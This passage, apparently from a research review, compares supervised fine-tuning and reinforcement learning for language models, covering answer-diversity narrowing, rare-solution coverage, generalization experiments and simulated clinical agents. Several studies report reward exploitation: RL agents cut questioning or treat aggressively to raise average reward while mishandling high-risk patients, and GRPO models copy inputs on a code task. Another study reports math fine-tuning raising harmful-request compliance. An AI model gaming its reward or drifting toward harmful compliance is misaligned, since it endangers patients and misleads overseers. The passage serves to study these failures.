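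A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has lost alternative ways to solve a problem. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes with only one correct sequence of moves, and pass@k still fell early in training. These models had no alternative solutions to lose, so they must have become less able to solve some of the mazes.

Whether training on a correctness reward narrows a model's answers also depends on how the algorithm uses the reward. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which randomly change the network's weights, score each altered model by its reward, and move the weights toward the changes that scored well. After training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GRPO fell below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies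 used the same kind of reward but improved average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, though GRPO gained more on pass@1.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

A benchmark score measures how many problems a model solves but gives little information about how many different solutions it can still produce. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, could count these solutions because they used the number puzzle Countdown, for which a program can list every valid solution. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can write 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li measured coverage as the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once in 320 samples.

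They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older RL method that uses a second network to predict reward. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while coverage fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. In a public series of GRPO checkpoints, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

The 67% figure depends on the starting point. The PPO base model covered only 9.7% of solutions, largely because it rarely wrote answers in the required format, so even the final model covered slightly more. Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. The narrowing is real, since coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6% on 58 problems that the model solved at both steps.

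To test whether the model could still use the missing solutions, Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, then gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let it finish. At step 275, the model completed a solution from a chosen group in 1.8% of attempts without an opening and in 21.2% with one. Picking the remaining steps at random would succeed about 7% of the time. At step 50, the model had succeeded in only 11.3% of attempts with an opening. Training had made the model better at carrying out these solutions but less likely to start them.

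The likelihoods of valid solutions changed in a similar way. Between steps 25 and 275, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 for tokens before the first operation and by 0.28 for those after it. The later part contains more tokens, so the drops in total log-probability are proportionally closer, at 8.5 and 3.1.

The opening helped more with solutions that had originally been less rare. For 28 groups that the model had used at step 50 but never produced in 320 samples at step 275, the opening led to a correct solution 52.9% of the time. For a wider set of 276 groups that the late model never produced, it did so 8.7% of the time. After RL, solutions the model had used at step 50 may still be easy to recover, while those in the wider set remain hard to recover.

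Developers can restore some of the older habits without more training, because earlier versions of the network partly retain them. Zhou and Li averaged the weights of nine late layers with their values at step 50. This raised coverage on 100 test problems from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1. Prompting the model to use a different method barely helped.

The narrowing does less harm on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Zhou and Li compared a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters with a version trained directly by RL. The variety of first calculations, measured by entropy, fell by 30%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) barely changed, from 75.4% to 76.0%.

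### What supervised examples add

Zhou and Li also took the model that the GRPO series started from and trained it by SFT on 8,000 other Countdown problems. A solver wrote up to one, two, four or eight solutions for each problem, with different openings where possible. The table compares the results, in percent, on the same 135 test problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solutions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
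| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT, one solution per problem | 12.0 | 85.6 | 47.1 |
| SFT, up to two | 22.1 | 89.3 | 55.1 |
| SFT, up to four | 33.3 | 91.6 | 70.9 |
| SFT, up to eight | 29.3 | 90.3 | 76.6 |

This is the most direct support for the claim that supervised examples cover rare answers. Coverage rose with the number of training solutions per problem, and the SFT models solved far more problems within 256 attempts than the late GRPO model did. With one solution per problem, however, SFT had almost the same accuracy and coverage as GRPO at step 25, so the broader coverage came mostly from showing the model several solutions.

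This comparison favors SFT in two ways. First, the SFT model was given correct solutions from a solver, while the RL model had to find them during training. Few real tasks have a program that can list every good answer. Second, the SFT models were less accurate. Zhou and Li looked for SFT checkpoints with a pass@1 near GRPO's 42.9%, but the best in the table reached 33.3%. Some of SFT's extra variety may therefore reflect an earlier stage of learning, since the GRPO model's answers were also more varied when it was less accurate.

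Starting with broad supervised training also did not protect the model from later narrowing. Zhou and Li trained the four-solution SFT model with GRPO for another 500 steps, and the entropy of its responses fell to 0.085, meaning its next token was usually almost certain. They did not report coverage afterward, so how many solutions the model lost is unknown.

The result was milder for OLMo-3 7B, an open model trained in a larger pipeline of SFT, then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and then RL. From the SFT stage to the end, pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, and pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%. The entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. The earlier stages may have helped, but OLMo-3 also differs from the Qwen models in its data and RL recipe, so the comparison can't show which of these caused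 the milder result.

### Whether RL adds new solutions

Losing rare answers would matter less if RL also taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before. Yue and colleagues began this dispute in 2025 when they found that base models overtake RL models at large k. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reports that Yue and colleagues found at most 1% of problems on two mathematics benchmarks were solvable only by the RL model, with up to 1,024 samples per problem.

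*ProRL* (2025), the main reply, argues that RL extends the set of problems a model can solve if training runs long enough. On that view, the earlier models trained too briefly, or with too little exploration, to find new solutions.

Yang examined what RL had gained in 20 released models by comparing each with the model it started from. All 20 starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. Such models often run out of tokens before they answer, so a higher score may only mean that the RL model writes more briefly. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

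- Finishing is the change that comes from answering within the token limit more or less often.
- Reliability is the change in how often an answer is right once the model finishes.
- Reach is what the RL model scores on problems where the starting model finished all eight samples and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

The subtraction in the third part matters because eight samples can miss a rare success. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of getting it wrong eight times in a row. Without the subtraction, this luck would look like new ability.

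On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, RL raised pass@1 by an average of 1.7 points through finishing, 2.6 through reliability and 0.3 through reach. For the 16 models that already finished nearly all their answers before RL, almost all of the gain came from reliability. No model gained more than 2.1 points through reach on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets.

Yang checked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem, and 3.5% held up as new solutions. In one group of 121 cases, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Yang also took a random sample of problems that the starting model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and looked for the step that made the RL model's answer right. Language-model readers found all 26 decisive steps somewhere in the starting model's attempts, often in wrong solutions where the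 model stated the step but failed to carry it through.

These comparisons also suggest that, over a few samples, RL loses about as many problems as it gains. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, there were 392 cases where only the RL model solved a physics problem and 457 where only the starting model did. Eight samples are too few to show what happens to answers with a probability of one in a thousand, so Yang's results are weaker evidence about the rarest answers than tests of pass@256 are.

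One of the 20 models was ProRL v2, a successor to the model in *ProRL*. At its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its whole gain in physics came from finishing more answers within the limit. Across the 20 models, longer training correlated only weakly (0.13) with a stricter measure of reach, which counts a problem only if the trained model solves it in at least half its samples. This weakens the case for prolonged RL, but Yang's definition of reach excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it ran out of tokens on them at least once. Counting those problems would give ProRL v2 a reach of 6.7 points. The tests also covered only physics and mathematics, so prolonged RL might still add solutions in areas where the starting model had less practice.

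### Objectives that favor rare successes

Other researchers accept that standard RL neglects rare successes, so they change the objective. Tajwar and colleagues (2026) introduced MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success probability p, whereas plain RL maximizes p itself. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) shows that this change divides the plain RL gradient by p. For a prompt with one correct answer, the plain RL gradient is p times the SFT gradient, so dividing by p leaves the SFT gradient.

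That holds only with unlimited rollouts, because changing the objective cannot reinforce an answer that the model did not sample. With a group of N rollouts, the average multiplier is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that the group contains a success. At p = 0.01, this is 0.077 for eight rollouts and 0.72 for 128. With eight rollouts, MaxRL gives the answer about three times as much weight as GRPO does, but SFT still gives it 13 times as much as MaxRL.

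Ramasubramanian and colleagues extend the idea to rewards between 0 and 1, such as the speed of a program. Policies with similar average rewards can differ in how good their best samples are. A policy that always earns 0.5 has about the same average as one that earns 0.44 nine times in ten and 1.0 otherwise, but the best of ten samples from the second averages about 0.8. Their method, TailRL, treats every reward level as a threshold and maximizes the average log-probability of exceeding it. This gives more weight to levels that the policy rarely reaches.

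TailRL reportedly learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximize average reward failed. On a task of making code faster, its best of 1,024 samples ran 7.7 times as fast as the original, while GRPO and another standard method learned to copy the input. These tasks suit TailRL well because a rare result is much better than a typical one.

MaxRL helps with prompts that the model rarely solves, but it doesn't favor a rare correct solution over a common one to the same prompt. It multiplies their credit by the same factor, so the 24-to-1 ratio in the earlier example remains. TailRL has the same limitation when the two solutions earn the same reward.

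Cue-GRPO, a method from Cao and colleagues, changes that ratio. It clusters correct rollouts by signs of how they solve the problem, such as modular arithmetic or a division into cases, and gives more credit to each rollout in a small cluster. If seven correct rollouts fall into clusters of four, two and one, GRPO gives the clusters 57%, 29% and 14% of the credit. Cue-GRPO's main reweighting step gives them 38%, 33% and 29%, before final limits on the weights. In experiments with two models, Cue-GRPO improved results on AIME, a mathematics competition, mostly when the models sampled many answers per problem, and added about 6% to training time. The clusters depend on a fixed list of 27 textual and symbolic cues for mathematics, so other subjects would need another way to recognize different solutions.

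### Users who take one answer

Narrowing can be an improvement for the many users who ask a question once and take the first answer. In the GRPO series that Zhou and Li examined, pass@1 rose by 31 points while pass@256 fell by 13. The earlier model was already ahead at 64 samples, 63.3% to 57.0%, so someone who can draw that many samples and recognize a correct answer would prefer the earlier model.

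Losing variety may also not matter to a user who only wants the answer, if all the solutions lead to the same one. Zhou and Li describe a word problem about baking cookies. The Qwen base model worked backward from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After RL, none of its 64 attempts did this, and 53 used the same algebraic equation.

Losing rare answers matters more when a developer plans to sample many answers and check them, as in programming or formal proof. It also matters more when the developer wants to continue RL later, since further training can only reinforce answers the model still produces. Another concern is that the favored answer may be right for most prompts but wrong for an unusual one, such as a question about a rare high-risk patient, and the user may have no second sample to compare it with.

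## The case that the training data matter more than the method

Most comparisons of SFT and RL change both the method and the training data. The SFT model typically learns from one answer per prompt, written by another model, while the RL model learns from many answers of its own. Researchers who hold the third position argue that this difference in data causes much of what others attribute to the methods. They mainly dispute a claim about generalization, meaning performance on inputs unlike the training examples. The dispute matters for rare prompts because training data often contain few examples like them.

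### A card game and a navigation task with changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the card game, the model must write an equation that equals 24, using each of four playing cards once. The training prompts state that jacks, queens and kings count as 10, while the test prompts state that they count as 11, 12 and 13. A model can adapt by following the stated rule, but not if it has learned to write 10 for every king. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. Training uses compass directions such as "northeast", and the test uses relative ones such as "slightly left".

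Chu and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and continued training with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. The table gives the results under the changed rules. The card scores are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
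| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In every row, SFT's drop accounts for more of the gap than RL's gain does. RL gained more when the rules stayed the same and the surroundings changed. After training on streets in New York, the RL model completed 14 of 18 test routes in nine cities, up from 3 before training. The SFT model completed 2, down from 3.

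In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL worked only after SFT had stabilized the model's output format. When they applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the checker could not extract an answer to reward. But too much SFT made the model overfit to the training rule, and RL could not correct this.

The RL model also practiced correcting its mistakes, because a checker flagged wrong equations and the model could try again. With one attempt, RL improved the card score under the changed rule by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts. The main SFT data consisted of single expert answers with no errors or feedback, so Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on sequences that included both. Performance under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that the memorization comes from SFT itself, not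 its data.

That test varied only one property of the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes most of the memorization to prompts that never change. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on its decision-making benchmarks. But Chu and colleagues also trained their RL models under a single rule, and those models did not collapse, so unvaried prompts cannot be the whole explanation. SFT seems to need varied prompts more than RL does.

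### As many answers for SFT as for RL

RL with eight rollouts per prompt trains on eight times as many answers as SFT with one example per prompt. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this difference in stages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, in areas such as science, planning and healthcare. RL raised the average score on these benchmarks from the base model's 33.8 to 43.8.

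The answers for SFT came from the stronger model Qwen3-14B and from the finished RL model. SFT first trained on one correct answer per question. It then trained on as many correct answers to each question as RL had found during training, about 39,600 in total, which brought it close to RL. The last step added about 98,600 wrong answers, so that SFT trained on as many answers as RL had.

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per question | As many answers as RL |
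|---|---|---|
| RL model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

SFT trained the model to imitate the wrong answers in the same way as the right ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers helped because they still contain correct intermediate steps. Longer training alone does not explain the improvement, since repeating a smaller set of answers with the same compute gave lower scores.

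These results support the view that data matter, but the best data came from RL. SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers alone remained seven points behind RL even at full size. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points over RL is too small to show that SFT generalizes better. The standard error of each average is about 0.4 points, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat training with different random seeds. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, RL scored 42.5 and the best mixture 42.6.

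Part of the original gap may come from how the answers were formatted. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1%, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to extract an answer. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap between that model and the RL model. On the other ten benchmarks, RL averages 44.7 and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers averages 41.7. SFT on a mixture with 70% of answers from the RL model averages 44.5, even with only one answer per question.

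Hou and colleagues also examined whether the extra answers helped by covering rare ways of solving a problem. A language model identified 138 methods in the answers, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, but this is partly true by definition, since a method counted as covered once it appeared 100 times.

Hou and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled test. They trained one model only on answers that used common methods and another on unfiltered answers. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods 455 times and the second 550 times, but the first reached a correct answer with them only 40 times, compared with 108 for the second. Training on examples of rare methods seems to have mostly improved how well the model used them, rather than how often.

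They also prove, for a one-layer network, that SFT generalizes to methods that are common enough in its data, while RL generalizes to all of them. The conditions of the proof favor RL, because the untrained network gives all correct answers to a question about the same probability and the update uses the exact expected reward. A base model that strongly prefers one solution and learns from eight samples meets neither condition, so the theorem does not contradict the evidence that RL loses rare answers.

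### Training length, solution quality and model size

Even with a fixed dataset, the result of SFT depends on when training stops. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or declines in other abilities. Stopping there would have suggested that SFT does not generalize. With eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically fell at first and then rose above the base model's. The final score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 63.3%, up from 44.1%.

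Ren and colleagues then held the number of updates and the batch size fixed. The model scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond after eight passes over about 2,500 examples, and 46.8% after one pass over 20,000 examples. Hou and colleagues instead found that distinct answers were better than repeated ones. The two experiments used different models, data and learning rates. Their results may disagree because long solutions from a larger model take more repetition to learn than answers close to the model's own.

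The solutions in the training data mattered as much as the training schedule. The table shows GPQA-Diamond scores for the same base model after SFT on four datasets of about the same size. The first three datasets use the same questions.

| SFT data | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-32B's final explanations only | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-32B's long reasoning and explanations | 63.3 |
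| Long reasoning about Countdown puzzles | 53.0 |

Training on the human-written solutions, some of which skip steps, made the model worse. The Countdown data contain no science and almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model probably learned procedures such as checking a result and abandoning a failed approach. Smaller models benefited less from the same mathematics data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model barely improved or got worse on every benchmark and kept writing overly long answers.

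The training also changed how models responded to harmful requests, although every example was about mathematics. After SFT on the long reasoning, the model rationalized complying in 67.3% of responses, for example by calling the request educational. The figure was 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% after SFT on the explanations alone. Training on a dataset can therefore improve reasoning in other subjects while causing unwanted drift in behavior unrelated to its examples.

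Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same questions, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. But this comparison too changed the data along with the method, because the SFT examples came from a 32-billion-parameter model while GRPO had only the 14-billion-parameter model's own attempts. Total compute also differed, and Ren and colleagues do not claim a general advantage for SFT.

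### Answers from the model's own checkpoints

If the source of the answers causes much of the forgetting, SFT should forget less when its examples resemble what the model would write during training. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, test a method based on this idea, trajectory-mixed supervision:

1. Run ordinary SFT and save ten evenly spaced checkpoints.
2. Have each checkpoint write an answer to every training prompt.
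3. Return to the original model and train it by SFT again. A quarter of the time, use the original example answer. Otherwise, use the answer of a randomly chosen checkpoint.

The method needs no reward and no check of the checkpoints' answers, so some of the training examples may be wrong.

It addresses a mismatch between a fixed example and a changing model. During SFT, a model may become more likely to produce a valid solution that differs from the example, but the loss still trains it to reproduce the example's exact wording. Khan and colleagues measure the mismatch by the SFT loss on problems held out of training.

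The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. MATH is one of the training tasks, and the other two columns are science and reading tests that were not used in training.

| Training | MATH | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.0 | 80.5 | 53.6 |
| SFT, larger model's answers | 80.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| SFT, original model's answers | 77.4 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
| SFT, final checkpoint's answers | 79.6 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
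| Trajectory-mixed supervision | 81.1 | 79.2 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 53.1 |

Models trained with trajectory-mixed supervision kept nearly as much of their earlier ability as models trained with GRPO, at similar accuracy, and gave more varied answers than models trained with ordinary SFT. With a smaller Qwen model, pass@100 on MATH was 66.0% after SFT on one reference solution per problem, 74.0% after trajectory-mixed supervision and 73.9% after GRPO. So SFT can have worse coverage than RL when its examples show only one solution per problem. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments, SFT's coverage also grew with the number of solutions per problem in the training data.

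The evidence that mismatch causes the forgetting is weaker. In one SFT run, the held-out loss fell until step 1,000 and then more than doubled. Khan and colleagues interpret the rise as growing mismatch. But two-thirds of the forgetting (14.6 of the 21.7 points eventually lost on ARC-Challenge) had happened by step 1,000, while the measured mismatch was shrinking.

The row for SFT on the original model's answers is also hard to explain this way. Those answers were closest to the starting policy, yet the model lost 28.7 points on ARC-Challenge. Training settings may have contributed, since Joshi and colleagues removed most of SFT's forgetting in some experiments by tuning the learning rate and batch size. The variety of the examples may matter too. Trajectory-mixed supervision draws answers from ten checkpoints in random order, so the new model may see an answer from the last checkpoint at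 its first step. The examples therefore track the new model only loosely, but they include many ways to answer.

### Weighting each token by its probability

Changing the SFT loss can also make SFT behave more like RL. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute SFT's unstable training and poor generalization to its implicit reward of 1/π(y | x). Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability p. The algorithm treats p as a constant when computing the gradient.

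The table compares the two losses on one likely and one unlikely token. The last two columns give the size of the gradient on the token's score before the softmax, which is 1 − p for SFT and p(1 − p) for DFT.

| Token probability | SFT loss | DFT loss | SFT gradient | DFT gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT pushes the unlikely token up about twice as hard as the likely one, while DFT pushes the likely token up about 25 times as hard as the unlikely one. DFT's gradient, p(1 − p), is the gradient plain RL would give on average if this token were the only correct choice. DFT is therefore closer to RL than SFT is, and it shares RL's weakness with rare content. If one adjustable score sets the token's probability and training follows the exact gradient, DFT takes about 19 times as long as SFT to raise the probability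 from 0.01 to 0.5.

DFT, however, weights each token separately, whereas RL gives credit to whole answers. If each token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so weighting by the whole answer would leave the example with almost no effect on training. With token weights, the model still learns the ordinary parts of an unlikely answer but learns little from the surprising tokens, which could be the name of an uncommon drug or the first step of an unfamiliar solution. In Countdown, the solutions that RL made rarer were unlikely mainly because of their openings, to which DFT would give the least weight.

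Wu and colleagues point out that DFT does the opposite of focal loss, an older method that, like F-GRPO, gives more weight to examples a model handles badly. They argue that overfitting is now a bigger problem for language models than underfitting.

DFT worked well on mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 problems with example solutions. The model's average accuracy over five benchmarks was 21.3% before training, 23.6% with SFT and 37.2% with DFT. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

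The training data may explain part of this advantage. The solutions came from the NuminaMath collection, and Ren and colleagues describe the data in this study as uneven in quality. A loss that ignores surprising tokens also ignores many mistakes, so DFT may partly work as a filter for poor examples. But the loss cannot distinguish a mistake from a correct fact that the model hasn't learned. A model already trained heavily on mathematics can do without some surprising tokens, but one that is learning about a rare disease may need them.

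### What RL still does differently

In RL, the model produces the answers it trains on. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the best SFT data came from a finished RL model, and an earlier RL run determined how many correct answers to include for each question. Other developers can use such data without running RL themselves, but producing the data required RL.

RL also updates its data as the model improves. GRPO learns only from questions that the model gets right in some attempts and wrong in others, so training shifts to harder questions as the model masters the easier ones. A fixed SFT dataset does not adjust. Trajectory-mixed supervision approximates the changing answers, but it cannot favor the better ones because it has no reward.

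The two methods also differ in how they treat failed answers. SFT makes a failed answer in its dataset more likely, while GRPO makes it less likely. In plain RL, if a wrong answer earns zero reward, only correct answers contribute to the expected gradient. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which gives failures a negative score, but this mainly reduces the noise from small samples rather than changing the average direction of the update. This fits the chemistry result in *RL's Razor*, where leaving out failed answers hardly changed forgetting.

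SFT on data matched to RL's can also underweight hard prompts, as RL does. A question that the RL model solved in seven of eight attempts supplies seven correct SFT examples, and one that it solved once supplies one. Only about 10,000 of the 17,391 questions that Hou and colleagues used had any correct answer during RL. In the dataset matched on all rollouts, the other 7,000 or so appear only with wrong answers. Training on that dataset still raised average scores, perhaps because the reasoning in the wrong answers was partly sound. But if a rare kind of emergency were among those prompts, the model would learn nothing from a group of wrong answers under GRPO, and would learn to repeat them under SFT. To teach the right response, a developer would need to add a correct example from a person or a stronger model.

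## Whether RL mends or widens gaps on rare, high-risk cases

Some emergencies seldom appear in prompts, and the model seldom responds correctly when they do. Murphy and Saenz built simulated patients to study how RL affects such cases. In two of their three tasks, RL raised the average reward while the model got worse at handling high-risk patients. In research on mathematics and document parsing, RL instead reduced a weakness that imitation had left or created.

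### An agent that asks questions and then decides

The model, MedGemma-4B, starts with an incomplete case, such as an adult with chest pain and no test results. At each turn it either asks about one finding or chooses a clinical action, which ends the episode. When it asks, a program looks up the finding in the patient's hidden record and reports whether it is present. The diagnostics task has 18 findings, five possible actions and three hidden levels of severity. The other two tasks are about prescription refills and the dose of a drug that prevents blood clots.

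The reward for an episode is

U(hidden state, action) − 0.03 × number of questions,

where U is a score that Murphy and Saenz chose for each combination of patient and action. For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, asking four questions and then starting emergency treatment earns 0.83. Asking one question and admitting the patient to hospital earns 0.17.

Because the simulator's probabilities are known, Murphy and Saenz could compute the best policy exactly. After each answer, this policy compares acting now with asking another question. Suppose a question has a 20% chance of revealing that a different action would score 0.40 higher. Asking then gains 0.08 on average, which exceeds the 0.03 penalty for a question, so the policy asks. If the chance were 5%, the gain would be only 0.02 and the policy would act. In diagnostics, the best policy asks 3.9 questions on average and scores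 0.161 higher than the best fixed action.

Murphy and Saenz report two measures for each group of patients. Value is the average reward. Support is the share of patients for whom at least one of twelve rollouts comes within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. Like pass@12, support can be high even if the model usually fails.

### Higher averages and worse results for high-risk patients

The table shows results for outcome-only GRPO, which uses the formula above as its reward and gives no separate credit for good questions. In the dosing task, "high-risk" means a high risk of clots.

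| Task and model | Overall value | High-risk value | High-risk support | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics, base model | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Diagnostics, RL | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Refills, base model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 0.00 | 2.2 |
| Refills, SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| Refills, SFT then RL | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| Dosing, base model | −0.022 | 0.396 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
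| Dosing, RL | −0.012 | 0.627 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

The diagnostics figures after RL are averages over three training runs, but the test set of 60 patients contained only two at high risk. The base model could handle one of them, and after one of the three RL runs it no longer could. Murphy and Saenz therefore treat the high-risk result as an illustration, not a precise estimate. The fall in the number of questions is better established, since it was measured across all 60 patients and varied little between runs.

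The refill task comes closest to the common claim. SFT on 800 example dialogues raised high-risk support from zero to 1.00 but lowered the overall value, because the model asked low-risk patients too many questions. RL then raised the overall value above the base model's, but the high-risk value fell below the base model's. Murphy and Saenz attribute the higher average to shorter dialogues. But asking 1.5 fewer questions accounts for only 0.045 of the 0.113 gain in overall value, so more than half of the gain must have come from better-scoring actions. These results come from a single run with seven high-risk patients.

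High-risk support stayed at 1.00 after RL even though high-risk value fell by more than 80%. A developer who tracked only support would have missed the drop in value.

In the dosing task, RL also halved the number of questions, yet patients at high risk of clots did better. Murphy and Saenz found that the model had learned to treat aggressively based on little information, which happened to suit these patients. They class this as an exploit, not an improvement in judgment. A shortcut can therefore help or harm a rare group, depending on whether it favors the action that group needs.

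### How the average can rise while a 2% group gets worse

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are emergencies. One policy asks every patient four questions, and another asks every patient only one. Both choose the right action for ordinary patients, which earns a reward of 0.90 before the penalty for asking questions. For emergencies, the rewards are the same as for the abdominal-pain patient above.

| Policy | 980 ordinary patients | 20 emergencies | Average |
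|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.781 |
| One question | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.856 |

Asking one question instead of four raises the reward by 0.09 for each ordinary patient, or 88.2 in total, and lowers it by 0.66 for each emergency, or 13.2 in total. The average reward rises by 0.075 although the model now mishandles every emergency. The four-question policy would score higher only if mishandling an emergency lowered the reward by more than 4.4, nearly seven times the 0.66 in this example. If the reward undervalues emergencies this much, a better RL algorithm will only find the harmful policy faster.

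That cannot fully explain the diagnostics result. The best policy for the same reward asked more than twice as many questions as the RL model, so a more careful procedure would have earned more reward. RL failed to find it for at least two likely reasons. Outcome-only GRPO gives every token in a dialogue the same score, so it does not distinguish a decisive question from a useless one. The model also saw few emergencies. High-risk patients made up 3% of one diagnostics test set and 7% of another, which suggests the 300 training cases included roughly 10 to 20 of them.

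### Rewarding informative questions

Murphy and Saenz tried to fix the first problem by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's hidden state. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when the state is certain. Their method, credit-assignment GRPO, adds a bonus of λ times the reduction in entropy to the training reward but not to the test reward.

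The right value of λ depends on the task. In the dosing task, a useful question lowers entropy by about 0.33. At λ = 0.1, that earns a bonus of 0.033, just above the 0.03 penalty for asking. The trained model asked 2.7 questions, close to the best policy's 3.0. At λ = 0.03, the bonus was smaller than the penalty, and the model asked only 1.2. At λ = 0.2, it asked 4.1, and overall value fell to −0.091.

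In diagnostics, the bonus raised overall value to 0.313 and returned high-risk value to 0.157, about where it had been before RL. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the 35 moderate-risk patients, whose support was 0.67 with the bonus, up from 0.38 with outcome-only GRPO. In the refill task, though, the bonus only delayed the damage, and high-risk value fell from 0.205 at an early checkpoint to 0.043 at the end.

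Decoupled GRPO, a more elaborate method, trains questioning and deciding in separate updates. At its best checkpoint in diagnostics, it had a high-risk value of 0.248 and handled both high-risk patients in at least one rollout. But it asked 4.4 questions on average, and support among low-risk patients was 0.04, down from 0.48. Murphy and Saenz chose that checkpoint using the test patients, so its results look better than they would on new patients. Twenty training steps later, high-risk value had fallen back to 0.158.

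### Supervised examples with the emergencies removed

To test whether RL can repair a gap in supervised data, Murphy and Saenz removed high-risk examples from the SFT data for diagnostics. When they removed all of these examples, the trained model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled dialogue, so RL had no successful attempt to reinforce.

With 30% of the high-risk examples left, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled dialogues. Murphy and Saenz then trained this model further with each of their two modified forms of GRPO and tested it on 200 patients, including 14 at high risk.

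| Model | Overall value | High-risk value | High-risk support | Low-risk support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with 30% of high-risk examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Then credit-assignment GRPO | 0.236 | 0.092 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Then decoupled GRPO | 0.292 | 0.040 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

After SFT, the model handled every high-risk patient at least once in twelve attempts, but its typical attempt was poor. Credit-assignment GRPO improved the typical attempt but made the best attempts much rarer. Unlike in the earlier results, overall value fell while high-risk value rose.

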